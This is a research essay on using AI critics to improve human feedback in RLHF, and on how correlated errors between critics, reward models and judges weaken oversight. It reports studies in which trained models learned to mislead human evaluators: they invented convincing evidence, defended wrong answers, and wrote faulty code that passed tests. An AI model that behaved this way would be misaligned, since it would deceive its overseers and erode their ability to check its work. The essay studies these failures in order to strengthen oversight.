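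Planting the flaw and describing it to the labellers addresses this directly. If 90% of them then recognise the serious critique, the gap becomes 2.2 points in its favour. Asking for ratings instead of comparisons could also help, because the serious critique would average 4 points even if only 40% recognised it. But Casper's team note that people's ratings are often poorly calibrated.

Correct labels still don't guarantee a correct reward model, since many rules can fit the same data. If every sound critique in the training set quotes a line of code and names a failing input, the reward model may learn to reward that format. A critic could then get a high score by claiming that the code fails on an input it handles correctly. Running the code on that input would expose the mistake, but a reward model that only reads the critique can't do that.

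### Truthful or persuasive

CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, so training with a reward model's scores can make a critic more truthful. But there is a worry that a reward model learns what people approve of, and a model trained on its scores can gain approval by fooling them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two kinds of task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Its reward came either from a reward model trained on people's ratings of such arguments or from a general one trained on chat preferences. Another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how the study's participants checked code.

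The team then paid 35 freelancers to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong human verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
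| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

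Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training code had cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all, so they had no way to reward correct answers, and the policy had little chance to learn them.

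Chandna's team fixed the experiment with the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, switching to the newer Llama 3.1, and having the policy reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying around 50%. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the policy's passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from giving both models the full passages.

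They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models in the other two rows. The programming experiment had also cut off about a third of its prompts, but in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a LessWrong version of the article, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the programming result. The post also includes a reply from Wen's side, which argues that truncation is common in training software and that hiding the passage simulates people not having time to read it.

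The dispute suggests that training favors persuasion over accuracy when the reward can't depend on the truth. If labellers only skim a critic's comments, the critic gets as much reward for a plausible false warning as for a real one, but if they run the code, a false warning lowers its reward. The critic's truthfulness therefore depends heavily on whether people can and do check its critiques. Replacing hurried people with a strong automatic judge doesn't remove the danger, since Liu's policies learned to mislead such a judge too. But neither Wen's team nor Chandna's trained a critic, so their results are only indirect evidence about critiques.

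### People with assistance

Saunders's labellers found more planted flaws with critiques than without, which was the clearest early evidence that critics help. More recent experiments have had mixed results, and they help explain when assistance works.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to fact-check sentences written by Gemini. Their AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On its own, it judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

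On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, people judged 71.3% correctly and the assistant 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the assistant's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people could also see the assistant's search results and quotations.

The researchers compared nine forms of assistance on these difficult sentences. Only the combination of search results and quotations significantly improved people's average accuracy.

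| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

Reasoning and verdicts helped most when the assistant was right, but people followed them too readily when it was wrong. Showing people two opposing explanations avoided that problem but didn't help them. This suggests that a critic should show people the faulty line and a failing input before, or instead of, a conclusion such as "this function is insecure".

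In a later round, Jain and colleagues used the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. The raters' unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences. Showing raters the assistant's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and let them question a model they knew was usually right. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its first answer. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped people when the model was wrong, but had no significant effect overall. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers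 online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better where people were more accurate than the AI. This fits the DeepMind result, where people helped most on sentences that were difficult for the assistant.

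Critiques don't always help with code either. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who started from an automated review reported more issues but didn't find more of the deliberately inserted ones. McAleese's critiques also didn't help contractors choose between competition programs. Critiques therefore make human feedback more reliable for some combinations of task, person and presentation, and developers have to measure which ones.

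### From better judgements to better models

A direct test would be to collect one set of preference labels with a critic's help and another without, train a policy on each, and compare the policies. None of the studies described so far ran such a test, and McAleese's team considered a similar experiment too expensive.

The best indirect support comes from experiments that changed the quality of the reward. Wen's models became more accurate when the reward tracked correctness, and Chandna's became more accurate when the models had the information they needed. These changes were much larger than the few points of accuracy a critic usually adds to human labels. Small gains may not carry over to the policy, since Malik's more accurate reward models often produced policies no better than less accurate ones did.

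Casper's team add that developers usually evaluate a model by human approval, which they also used to train it. If a critic persuades labellers to overrate long answers, the same labellers may then overrate the resulting model's long answers, making the experiment appear to succeed. A fair comparison needs a measure that the critic didn't influence, such as hidden tests or experts who work without the critic.

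Improvements on average can also leave rare, serious failures in place. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a limited amount of careful oversight can probably prevent harm in the average case but may miss these failures. It therefore discusses using AI judges, which are cheaper but less accurate, to cover far more cases. Critics could improve the careful oversight, but people would still see only a small sample of what a policy writes.

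Deployed code reviewers provide some further evidence. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer of OpenAI's accepted code changes now need later bug fixes, and that over 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments are positive. Other changes at the company could also have reduced the fixes. The delivery company DoorDash, which built its own reviewer, warns against relying on acceptance rates or thumbs-up ratings. It replays past code changes to test whether a reviewer finds real problems that people would act on. Even if critiques do reduce bugs, it is harder to show that they improve a model trained on human feedback.

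### The charge of circularity

Casper and colleagues say that AI assistance has a bootstrapping problem, because someone must first ensure that the assistant is reliable. A more specific objection to critics trained on a learned reward is that they learn to report whatever the reward model scores highly, so they seem unable to correct its errors.

People may recognise a flaw when a critique points it out, even if they missed it in the answer. Suppose labellers compare two functions and overlook a faulty startswith() check in one of them. The reward model for answers then learns not to penalise the flaw. Other labellers read a critique that names "/safedir_old/keys.txt" as a path the check wrongly accepts, try it, and find that the critique is right. The reward model for critiques learns to score such warnings highly, and a critic trained on it can help to correct the labels for answers.

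The objection does hold when people would reject a correct critique even after reading it. Both reward models then learn the same mistake, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that judges' scores alone can't identify an error that all the judges share.

A critic can correct more of a reward model's errors when the two miss different flaws. Suppose the reward model misses 20% of flaws and the critic misses 30%. If their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of flaws get past both. If the critic misses every flaw the reward model misses, 20% get past both, and the critic corrects none of the reward model's errors.

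Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the share of cases where both are wrong is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With error rates of 20% and 30%, this is 0.06 + 0.183ρ.

| Correlation | Flaws both miss | Reward model's misses that the critic catches |
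|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6.0% | 70% |
| 0.26 | 10.8% | 46% |
| 0.36 | 12.6% | 37% |
| 0.76 (full overlap) | 20.0% | 0% |

The correlation can't reach 1 here because the two error rates differ. The table's figures also hold only if people accept every correct critique. If they reject one in five, the undetected share with independent errors rises from 6% to 8.8%.

### What makes errors independent

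In a study by Gorbett's team, using models from different developers did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. The team had 15 models judge the same true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal state. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

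Accuracy can matter more than variety. In the example above, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of flaws that both miss from 12.6% to 10.8%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the critic misses 20% of flaws instead of 30%, the share falls to 9.8%.

More capable models may also share more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as their capabilities increased, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Adding more judges does little to solve this. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

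OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer use the same underlying model, so Trębacz's team watch for signs that the model avoids its own checks. Programmers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by a model and 53% of its comments on human-written code. The team consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But these rates don't measure shared blind spots, because a bug that the reviewer misses produces no comment.

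Human judgement is a more promising way to make the errors of critics and reward models differ. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 code changes with human reviews. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues people had raised, but about 40% of its additional comments identified meaningful problems. Critics and reward models can make use of this difference if they learn from different people, or from experts with more time. Splitting one set of labels between them would help less, because both halves would contain the labellers' common mistakes.

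Known bugs and tests provide a stronger check because they don't depend on what a judge notices. A planted bug is there even if every labeller and model misses it, and a program that opens a forbidden file fails the test even if its code reads well. But contractors can plant only the kinds of bug they think of, and a test covers only the inputs someone chose.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett's team asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether 61 is larger or smaller than 72. Two models that both accept both claims must share an error. For example, if two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and also both accept the true claim in 6 of those, the contradictions reveal 6 of the 10 shared errors, while the other 4 look like ordinary agreement.

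Developers can measure the overlap more fully by planting flaws in answers. In the example above, about 60 of 1,000 planted flaws would get past both the reward model and the critic if their errors were independent, and 200 would if their errors overlapped fully. If 130 got past both, the critic would have caught only 35% of the flaws the reward model missed, instead of the 70% expected with independent errors. The estimate applies only to the kinds of flaw planted, so developers also need experts to search some ordinary answers that both models passed.
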